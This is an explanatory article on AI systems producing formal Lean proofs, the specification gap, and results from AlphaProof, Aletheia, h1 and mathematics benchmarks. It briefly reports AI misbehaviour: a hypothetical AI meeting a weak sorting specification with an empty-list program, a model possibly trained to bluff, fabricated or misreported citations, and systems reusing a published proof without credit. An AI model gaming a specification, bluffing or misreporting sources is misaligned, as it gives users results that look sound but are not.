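# AI, formal proof and mathematical theory-building: how far they go and where specifications limit them

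## What is a formal proof, and what is the specification gap?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. People have produced such proofs since around 1970, slowly and mostly by hand. AI systems now produce them too, for research results as well as exercises. Most of this work is done in Lean, software developed by a nonprofit called the Lean FRO, whose *About* page keeps a history of the work. For September 2026, the page lists a computer-checkable version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic and a stronger bound on the gaps between prime numbers, which an OpenAI model helped to establish.

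The method also applies outside mathematics. "This program never returns a wrong answer" can be a theorem if somebody states it precisely enough, so some researchers hope that making proofs easier to produce will make software, and perhaps AI systems, safer. But wherever people use the method, a computer check settles only the formal statement, meaning the claim as written in the exact language. That claim may still differ from the one people wanted or fail to fit the world, and this difference is called the specification gap.

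### Proofs for readers and proofs for machines

A proof in a journal is an argument from one mathematician to others. It skips routine steps, assumes a great deal of background and sometimes relies on a picture. For example, to show that a network of points and lines is planar, an author may draw it with no lines crossing. A formal proof, as Hales explains in *Formal Proof* (2008), supplies every inference down to the axioms, the basic assumptions from which everything else follows, so a careful argument must replace the drawing.

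Hales's smallest example is 1 + 1 = 2. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 means S(0) and 2 means S(1). Addition has a definition in two parts: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then:

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2

The chain unpacks the definition of 1, moves the S outside the sum, drops the zero, and ends with the definition of 2. Anyone can check it by comparing symbols with rules, without an opinion on what numbers are.

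For anything bigger, the number of steps grows very quickly. Bourbaki, the French group that set out to rebuild mathematics on set theory, called a full formal write-up "absolutely unrealizable". Hales cites a calculation that writing the number 1 in Bourbaki's basic notation would take over 4 trillion symbols. Computers, foundations redesigned for practical use, and libraries that let each proof build on earlier ones have since made full formal proofs feasible.

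Experts disagree about how badly mathematics needed formal proof. Harrison, in *Formal Proof—Theory and Practice* (2008), calls the traditional social process of refereeing an anachronism, and there are good examples to support him. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for a decade before anyone found the flaw, and Littlewood once published a formula in which a missing plus sign turned an addition into a multiplication. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), is less worried. He argues that the foundations of the various fields are solid, that people find mistakes in new papers when they try to reuse the results, and that correctness is not the main benefit of formal proof. But he makes an exception for AI-generated mathematics, which he considers trustworthy only when it is formalized. That seems right, since a machine can produce plausible arguments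 faster than referees can read them.

### Lean, its kernel and its library

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people (or AI systems) write statements and proofs and which checks each step. It is also an ordinary programming language. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013, and a small theorem from his talk, de Moura's *Lean* (2026), is enough to show the parts. Slightly adapted, it goes like this:

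```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The top line is a definition that takes a natural number `n` (0, 1, 2 and so on) and gives back a `Prop`, a statement that may be true or false. The statement here is that there exists (`∃`) a number `k` with n = 2k + 1.

The last line is the theorem, labelled `three_is_odd`. The formal statement, `odd 3`, is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. The definition requires a number `k`, so the proof has to supply one, here 1, along with evidence that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. `by decide` makes Lean get that evidence by calculation. If `k` were 2, Lean would reject the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

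A theorem that covers infinitely many cases can take hardly more work to prove. De Moura also proves that the square of any odd number is odd. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is one more than twice an integer and therefore odd. Testing could not show this for every odd number. Harrison cites Fermat as a warning about relying on tested cases. Fermat conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime because the cases n = 0 to 4 are, but the number for n = 5 is divisible by 641.

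`decide` is an example of a tactic, a program that builds a piece of a proof. Tactics can be long and complicated, and they can have bugs. That does little harm, because whatever they build goes to the kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, explains the principle: if the search for a proof ends in an object that a small checker can verify, then nobody has to trust the search. The same goes for an AI system in the place of the tactic. It may guess, and guess badly, a thousand times, as long as the kernel turns the bad guesses away. (Independent checkers can repeat the kernel's work for those who don't want to rely on one program.)

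A proof in Lean normally rests on the rules of Lean's logic and three standard axioms, listed in *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference. One axiom lets a proof treat two statements as equal when each implies the other. Another lets it treat objects related in a chosen way as the same, as schoolchildren do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, lets it pick an element from any nonempty collection. A single command prints the axioms that a given theorem uses.

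Almost everyone builds on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, instead of starting from the axioms. By Rothgang's count, in August 2026 it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, though software generated many of the definitions. Someone proving a new theorem about prime numbers can import the definition of "prime" and everything others have proved about it, but the theorem's meaning then depends on the imported definitions. Mathlib has 60 reviewers, and Rothgang warns that a referee would still need to review the definitions even if the proof were certified.

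### Checking is mechanical, finding is a search

Harrison describes the asymmetry between checking and finding proofs in terms of numbers. Any text can be encoded as a number, so let m stand for a supposed proof and n for a statement. For any m and n, a program can decide whether m is a proof of n by checking each step against the rules. This takes no insight, and usually little time compared with finding the proof.

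If we are given only n, we can search for a proof by trying m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This method will eventually find a proof if one exists. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols each, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real proofs are much longer. If no proof exists, the search runs forever. Better provers shorten the search enormously by trying promising steps first, and AI can help choose those steps, but the search may still never end.

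According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, so a search for a proof or disproof of one of them in that system will never succeed. Turing and Church showed that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, so there is no general way to tell whether a search is slow or will never find a proof.

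The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a famous example of a statement that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove. Rothgang notes that the proof of this has itself been formalized. Still, these theorems rule out only a prover that settles every statement. They set no particular limit on how many of the statements people care about a good prover can settle.

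### The specification gap in a sorting program

A specification is a formal statement of what a program, system or theorem is supposed to achieve. A program's specification often consists of a precondition P(x), which describes the inputs x the program must handle, and a postcondition Q(x, y), which describes the acceptable outputs y for an input x. A program C is correct if, for every x that satisfies P(x), the output y = C(x) satisfies Q(x, y).

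Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that for every input list, no element of the output is greater than the one after it. An AI system sends back a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. The kernel accepts the proof.

Nothing has gone wrong with the proof. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so it counts as sorted. The fault lies in the specification, which forgot to ask that the numbers survive. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of Lean course notes, gives the repaired version, which in shortened form is:

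```
def CorrectSort (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Sorted (f xs) ∧ f xs ~ xs
```

This means that for every list `xs`, the output `f xs` is sorted and (`∧`) is a rearrangement (`~`) of the input, with every element appearing as often as before. For the input [3, 1, 2], the empty list now fails and only [1, 2, 3] passes. Requiring only a rearrangement wouldn't be enough either, since a program that returns its input unchanged would pass. An English remark in the notes gives the empty list as something that satisfies "permutation" alone, which is false for any non-empty input. The Lean definition below the remark is correct, but Lean cannot detect that the two disagree.

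`CorrectSort` completely specifies a sorting program's output but not its running time, which people also care about. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one meets the specification, and for a list of 20 numbers it might have to try 2.4 × 10^18 of them.

The empty-list problem also occurs in practice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it didn't require the result to contain *all* the common elements, so the empty list always satisfied it. An automated method caught the error by taking an example with a known correct output, altering the output, and checking whether the specification still accepted it.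 Such tests find some gaps, but somebody has to supply the correct outputs, and Lahiri argues more broadly that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

The precondition can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If no input satisfies P, then "for every x that satisfies P" covers no inputs, and every program counts as correct. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote such a case by hand in *Beyond Type-checking*. Their specification accepted all the right outputs in the test set and rejected all the wrong ones, a perfect score by the usual measure, but its precondition admitted none of the inputs that the program was supposed to handle. The example shows that a common way of scoring specifications can miss this error. Because it is handwritten, it doesn't show how often AI systems make the same mistake.

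Even a useful theorem can leave a gap of this kind. De Moura reports that an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data for every input under one gibibyte. That rules out a serious class of bugs. But a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave the data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. Evidence from testing is therefore needed too, and the Lean version also passed the library's test suite.

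### A statement that misses the intention, a model that misses the world

The problems so far have been mismatches between what people wanted and what they wrote. Harrison's four-level diagram shows another place where a mismatch can occur. The levels, from top to bottom, are the actual requirements, the mathematical specification, a mathematical model of the system, and the actual system. A proof shows that the model meets the specification. It doesn't show that the specification captures the requirements, or that the model matches the actual system.

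At the upper end, the formal statement may differ from what was intended, as the specification that allowed the empty list did. At the lower end, the model may differ from the real world. `CorrectSort` is about ideal lists of any length, whereas a real computer has finite memory, and the compiler that translated the program may have bugs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists what a user still trusts when running a verified program, including the absence of cosmic rays and of magnets on the hard drive.

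In an older case, which didn't involve computers, Frederick II of Prussia complained to Voltaire that Euler had calculated the machinery for a water jet in his garden and that it couldn't raise a mouthful of water to the reservoir. The king concluded that mathematics was vanity. Harrison thinks the builders probably hadn't followed Euler's advice, in which case the mathematics described a different machine from the one they built.

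Pure mathematics mostly avoids this second problem, because a theorem about primes doesn't describe a physical machine. But its formal statements can still fail to capture what their author meant. Software can have both problems, and the lower link in the diagram gets weaker as a statement covers more of the world. A claim about a sorting function needs a model of a computer, while a claim that an aircraft won't crash also needs a model of air, weather and pilots.

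Critics have used these two gaps to argue against formal verification in general. Harrison replies that testing has the same gaps, since the reference results may be wrong and the test environment may differ from the one where the system will run. For example, Intel found the division bug in its Pentium chip while using the faulty chip as the standard for testing its successor. This is a fair answer to people who prefer testing to proof, but it doesn't show that a proved system is safe.

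### Four tasks that people run together

"AI can do mathematics now" may refer to any of four tasks, and they differ in who or what can tell success from failure.

The kernel takes a statement and a proposed proof and checks whether the proof establishes the statement. Finding a proof from the statement alone can be extremely hard, but the kernel checks each attempt, so a prover gets a clear signal about whether it has succeeded.

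Stating the problem means turning something informal, such as a conjecture in a paper or a customer's wish, into a formal statement, and there is no clear signal that the result is right. Lean rejects ungrammatical statements, but the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can easily define a complicated proposition, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Its remedy is for an expert to read the statement and confirm what it means. For software, Nair and colleagues likewise separate writing specifications from writing code and proofs, and find that only the specification lacks a definitive check. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications too, but thinks people will still have to read them and say "yes, this is what I meant." Lahiri wants to automate as much of that as possible and save the user's attention for the points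 where a request is ambiguous. The two views are compatible, except perhaps on how much a person can leave unread.

Choosing concepts comes before all of this. Somebody had to decide that numbers of the form 2k + 1 deserved a name and that questions about them were worth asking. These choices are the core of theory-building, and a kernel can't help with them. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that journals judge whether a paper is interesting as well as correct, whereas Lean will certify even that 17 + 18 = 35.

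Fermat's Last Theorem shows how separate the tasks can be. By the time Anthropic announced its formalization, Mathlib already contained a statement of the theorem that its maintainers had checked. Andrew Wiles had published a proof long before, using concepts developed by generations of mathematicians. The remaining work was to produce a complete formal proof and check it.

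## How do AI systems find proofs?

A prover can't try every candidate proof, so it has to predict which attempts are worth making. Neural networks do this well, but they are much worse at detecting when an attempt is wrong. The main methods therefore pair a network with a checker, which can be Lean's kernel, another language model, or an ordinary program that computes a score.

### AlphaProof: learning from the checker

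In July, Google DeepMind (2024) reported that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. No AI system had reached medal level before. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes how AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error with a reward for success. Newer systems have overtaken AlphaProof, but it is still the clearest example of a prover that learned from a proof checker.

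A system that learns by trial and error needs problems to practise on. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, a translation system based on Gemini, Google's language model, turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. (Nature Asia (2025), in the publisher's press release, also gives 80 million.) That is about 80 statements per problem, and many of them presumably differ in meaning from the original. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because it is a definite statement and a proof of it is still valid.

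AlphaProof then treats each proof as a game, as domrigby (2025) explains in *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by one of the developers. A position in the game is an unfinished Lean proof, and a move is a tactic. Suppose the goal is to show that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for every natural number k. One possible move is induction on k. Lean then replaces the goal with two smaller ones, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The network proposes tactics for these, and Lean carries them out or returns an error. AlphaProof wins when no goals remain.

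Since every position allows many moves, the possible games form a tree. AlphaProof searches this tree much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go, searched lines of play, focusing mostly on promising branches. Unlike a chess move, the induction move leaves two smaller goals that both need proofs, so AlphaProof scores the position by the harder one. When a search ends in a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network more likely to choose the moves that led to it. The improved network can then prove harder statements, which gives it more proofs to learn from.

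For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues trained the system further during the attempt itself, on millions of variants of the target problem that the system generated. Rute (2024), in a Lean forum summary of an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives as examples the same claim for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound. The network learns nothing from a target it never proves, because it receives no reward, but it can prove some of the variants and learn from those.

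At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after several days of computing. One was the hardest in the contest, which only 5 of the 609 contestants solved, according to a Korean newspaper report, Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *From Solvers to Research*, that experts translated the problems into formal language. Four of the six problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all pairs (a, b) such that...". For these, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python code, according to a passage from the AlphaProof paper that a reader quotes in a forum thread, Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025). AlphaProof proved that (1, 1) was the only such pair, but it didn't propose that answer itself.

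### What the checker rewards

Lean gives an unusually reliable training signal. It returns the same result every time and rejects a wrong proof however well it reads, whereas human graders get tired, disagree with one another and sometimes give credit for a confident tone. A system can therefore train on tens of millions of statements that no person has looked at. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same check provides feedback during training and tests the finished proof.

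However, the proof checker only accepts or rejects, so a proof with a single gap in its last line fails just as gibberish does. This is why AlphaProof needed so many practice statements of different difficulty, and why it helped to generate easier variants of a hard target.

The kernel checks only the proof, so proving a dull theorem earns the same reward as proving a deep one. A system might still learn some mathematical taste indirectly, since a well-chosen lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one) can make a proof possible. But the reward is no higher for an interesting question than for a pointless one, or for a definition that will help other mathematicians later. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization is explicitly just as narrow, counting any correct solution whether or not anyone could read or reuse the code.

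### Aletheia: arguing in ordinary language

For the 2025 IMO, DeepMind used a general reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, instead of AlphaProof. Deep Think, which works through a problem in ordinary language before it answers, solved five of the six problems. The mathematician Eom Sang-il told Dong-A Ilbo that this approach is faster because Deep Think can cite a known result, as mathematicians do, while AlphaProof has to prove in code any theorem that Lean's library lacks.

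Research problems turned out to need more than a long think. In early 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, introduced Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system built on Deep Think. It has three parts, each of which consists of calls to a Gemini model:

1. A Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. A Verifier reads the solution and looks for flaws.
3. A Reviser tries to repair the flaws, and the result goes back for another check.

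The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. No formal language is involved.

Feng and colleagues observed that a model can often find mistakes in a draft it has just written, provided that the check is separate from the reasoning that produced the draft. They offer two possible explanations. Training may have rewarded the model for bluffing when it had no solution. Alternatively, a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported, in which case it helps to read the conclusion without the chain.

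The separate check also lets Aletheia give up on a problem. On 30 olympiad-level problems it returned 29 solutions, which scored 96% with human graders. On a set of PhD-level exercises it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, with an accuracy of just over 82%. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would trade some problem-solving power for fewer wrong answers, because expert time for checking is scarce. That seems plausible, but the accuracy on the PhD-level exercises also means that the Verifier approved a fair number of wrong solutions.

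Citations were a particular weakness. Without internet access, the underlying model cited a nonexistent paper to support a claim about knots. After training in web search, it invented far fewer papers but sometimes misreported real ones. In one case it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. This kind of error is worse because a referee has to read the cited paper to catch it. A Lean proof can't contain such an error, because it must import any earlier theorem it uses along with that theorem's proof.

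One approach is to find a proof in ordinary language and then formalize it. *OpenProver* (July 2026) translates a finished informal proof into Lean and uses error messages to repair the Lean version. If an error exposes a flaw in the argument itself, the system fixes the informal proof. The formal proof can be much longer than the informal one. Agents in *LeanMarathon* (2026) needed 8,513 lines of Lean, including 111 lemmas and theorems, to formalize a paper that grew out of one of Aletheia's solutions.

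*OpenProver* also describes formalization as often harder than finding the informal proof. At the frontier, that may already be out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, both as a written argument and in Lean. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes the company's figures: the search took about 88 hours, and formalization and verification another 17. (Hours on the clock aren't a measure of total computing, so the comparison is rough.)

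### AlphaEvolve: searching for constructions

For some problems, a good example is more useful than a long argument. Extremal problems are about how large or small something can be, and an example proves a bound on the answer. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane, the spheres are circles, and six fit around a seventh. Writing down the positions of the six proves that the answer is at least six, and a computer can confirm this by measuring distances.

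AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for such examples by evolving programs that produce them. Ju and Dong's *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the method, which builds on an earlier system called FunSearch. AlphaEvolve starts with a pool of programs and an evaluator, which runs each program and scores its output, for example by counting the spheres. A language model receives some of the programs and tries to write better ones. The evaluator scores these too, and the good ones join the pool. Dong-A Ilbo reports that AlphaEvolve repeats this cycle tens of thousands of times. In a test on 67 problems, it matched the best known result on most and improved it on some.

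The method works well for extremal problems because it can score candidates by how good they are. An arrangement of 500 spheres is better than one of 499, so even a candidate that breaks no record can help guide the search. Wrong candidates also do little harm. The mathematician Lee Kyu-hwan told Dong-A Ilbo that the system can be wrong eight times out of ten and still be useful, if the other two attempts contain fruitful ideas.

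But examples only settle one side of the question. Fitting six coins around another coin doesn't prove that a seventh won't fit, and neither does rearranging them, so that half needs a proof. A search for an object that doesn't exist just keeps failing. Adamczewski (2026) argues in *OEIS Open* that the vast majority of open problems also ask for a proof of a general statement, with no object that a program could check.

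### How agents write long Lean proofs

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. To write a long proof, it usually splits the theorem into lemmas, and Lean has a convenient device for this. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so that Lean can check everything around the gap. Here is a sketch of a proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd, with `odd` defined as before:

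```
theorem odd_times_odd (m n : Nat) (hm : odd m) (hn : odd n) :
    odd (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  have key : m * n = 2 * (2 * a * b + a + b) + 1 := by sorry
  exact ⟨2 * a * b + a + b, key⟩
```

The `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions into m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. The lemma `key` has no proof yet, and the last line derives the theorem from it. Lean accepts the sketch with a warning, so only the lemma is left to prove.

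The agent might first try `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, and get an error because the equation multiplies unknowns. It can complete the proof by substituting the values of m and n and then calling `ring`, Mathlib's tactic for algebraic identities. In a real project, the lemma may need lemmas of its own. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists several systems that work similarly, including Hilbert, which repeatedly splits difficult claims into smaller ones, and Theo, which writes definitions the library lacks and tests them by proving small lemmas about them.

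*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on open problems. The system combines most of the ideas so far. As Adamczewski explains, language models rewrite a population of proof sketches with `sorry` gaps, and AlphaProof can attempt individual gaps. The kernel can verify a finished proof but can't determine which of two unfinished sketches is closer to success, so another language model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty.

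A much simpler design also works. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta in October, a general model edits one Lean file. After every edit, Lean returns error messages and the goals that remain. The model can search Mathlib or test a fragment of proof at any time. When it submits the file, a separate program compares it with the original statement and rejects leftover gaps and added assumptions. After a rejection, a language model summarizes what worked and what failed, and the loop continues. Successful attempts took up to 1,123 rounds and up to 95 hours, and produced proofs of up to 7,124 lines.

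The details of such a loop greatly affect how many problems it solves. h1 solved 69 of 100 university contest problems, while a system that used the same model and budget but rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback solved 18. Invalid library imports caused 42% of that system's failed compilations. Without tools for searching the library and testing fragments, h1 solved 49. Summarizing every ten steps worked better than summarizing after every step, which discards useful context, or every 200 steps, by which point the context seems to become a burden. On open problems, it also helped to tell the model not to give up merely because a problem is open.

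h1 works on a single file, however. Larger developments need many agents that share lemmas and keep their definitions consistent, and Moalla and colleagues leave open what the best loop looks like at that scale.

### Which route is ahead

As of late 2026, the strongest systems combine formal and informal proving, which looked like competing approaches in 2024 and 2025. In these systems, general models reason in ordinary language, write Lean and use the checker's feedback. Specialised provers and elaborate hand-designed procedures have lost most of their lead.

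| Problems | General model in a simple loop | More specialised system | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 672 university contest problems (Moalla and colleagues) | 598 solved, about $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, about $1.47 per problem | Yes |
| 5 open problems posed by Paul Erdős (Moalla and colleagues) | 82.5% of attempts succeed, $121 per success | AlphaProof Nexus: 76%, $317 | Yes |
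| 100 research conjectures with known solutions (Moalla and colleagues) | 50 solved with a cap below $0.30 per problem; 78 with a stronger model | AlphaProof: 50 solved | No |
| 492 open conjectures about integer sequences (Adamczewski) | 147 resolved, about $10 each | AlphaProof Nexus: 44 resolved, about $10 each | No |

The last row is weaker evidence than the first two, even though it shows the largest gap. Its general model, Claude Opus 4.8, came out about three months after the one inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the gap may partly reflect a better model. The comparisons that use the same model are fairer, and they show a smaller advantage in the same direction. Moalla and colleagues read this as a case of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods plus more computing tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

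There are exceptions among the hardest problems. AlphaProof Nexus solved a sixth Erdős problem on which all sixteen h1 attempts failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues had likewise found in May that a basic agent could reproduce their successes on Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. Elaborate designs may therefore still help with problems at the limit of what a given model can do, although the next model often removes the advantage.

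An informal proof can draw on the whole literature and skip routine steps, but an expert then has to referee it. With a formal proof, an expert doesn't have to check the steps, but someone must first state the problem in Lean, and anything missing from Mathlib adds work. Spending more money lets AI systems solve more problems with either approach, but the cost rises steeply. In Adamczewski's tests, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by roughly ten percentage points. OpenAI put the cost of its Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

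Agents can now write the missing formal mathematics, though perhaps not in a form that people can follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no traditional paper. Several independent checkers had confirmed the proof by the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of its arguments.

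## How much mathematics has AI proved, and did forecasters expect it?

Sixteen months before the Riemann proof, the best AI systems were still solving contest problems for teenagers. Since then they have settled hundreds of research questions. Two were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. But companies usually announce successes and say little about failures, so a long list of theorems is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. To estimate that, we need to know how many problems it tried, which only part of the record includes.

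### Olympiad medals and 700 Erdős problems

At the 2025 IMO, an OpenAI system and Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points. Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, according to Scientific American. But contest problems, unlike open research problems, are guaranteed to have fairly short solutions.

Aletheia's run on Paul Erdős's problems is a better guide to research ability. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 of them on a website. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia all 700 that the site then marked as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had intended.

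Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of these solutions there and rediscovered the other four. Only four results were new, and two solved just one part of a problem. That is a success rate of four in 700, or about 0.6%. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

They concluded that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. When a website lists a problem as open, it means only that nobody has reported a solution to the site. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of the problems, apparently without its authors noticing. Another was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for selecting China's Olympiad team.

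### First Proof: unpublished problems and anonymous referees

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, largely avoids this difficulty. Its contributors supply problems they have solved in their own research but haven't published. Each problem therefore has a proof that an AI system can't look up, and the contributor knows how hard the proof was to find.

For the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. They didn't grade the answers or check how much people had helped. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice and asked experts to assess the output. By majority verdict, one run solved four problems and the other solved five. They report six out of ten by taking the better answer to each problem. OpenAI claimed six with an internal model, but one of its proofs soon turned out to be flawed, and the company acknowledged that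 people had guided the work. Publicly available models had solved two.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to work on them without human help. A technical fault prevented one solution, and thirty experts refereed the other 39 without knowing which system had produced each. A solution passed if it needed at most minor corrections, which the organisers defined as those so routine that nobody would have to check them.

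The ten problems weren't a random sample of research mathematics. Contributors had first tried them on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the ten. This filter made the set harder for AI, but every human proof had to fit in eight pages, which excluded the long developments that many theorems need.

Three of the four systems used a harness, a program that calls a model many times and uses some of those calls to check or improve the answers. The places below come from Castelvecchi (2026), *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, and the costs come from Abouzaid and colleagues.

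| System | Main model | Place | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and partners | GPT-5.5 Pro, with a harness | 1st (6 of 10 passed) | $3,186 |
| UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro, with a harness | 2nd | $4,799 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, no harness | 3rd | $117 |
| Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a harness | 4th (software faults disrupted the run) | $1,014 |

For seven of the problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. The two harnesses that beat plain ChatGPT cost 27 and 41 times as much.

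How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Three specialists in random processes had spent four to five weeks on one problem, and a system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks on a geometry problem, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the problems the systems failed to solve tended to be further from anything in the literature.

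A problem by the geometer Richard Schwartz shows how much a similar published proof can help an AI system. Schwartz adapted the problem from a theorem he had recently proved about paper Möbius bands, changing the setting so that no system could simply quote his result. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems passed, all by translating his published proof into the new setting, and none properly credited him.

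These scores are for public systems at the end of May 2026. The rules excluded unreleased models, and OpenAI had already announced a much bigger result from one by then.

### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

Suppose you place n points in the plane and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives almost 2n pairs, and a carefully scaled grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible count grows only barely faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as both simple to explain and mathematically deep, unlike most of the problems Aletheia had solved.

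A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July. Under the conjecture, any map built from polynomials that meets a simple condition can be undone by another polynomial map. Levent Alpöge found the counterexample with Claude Fable, a public Anthropic model. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

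OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. One of the ten settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside them. In the plane, the largest such shape has area 4.5, and the new proof gives the maximum in every dimension. Three others settle questions posed by Erdős. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

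That price doesn't include failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of those problems, so the success rate is unknown.

The same post reports an informal control experiment in which Alpöge gave the ten problems to Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five within a day, so at least half of the August results were probably within reach of a model that people could already use. However, Alpöge knew that an AI could solve these ten problems, which OpenAI hadn't known when it chose them.

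Brown had added that there were no Millennium Prize problems "yet". On 8 September, OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied. On 20 November the two announced a stronger solution of their own, as Understanding AI reports.

### The October release

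Later in September, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The company published those proofs and many others on 6 October.

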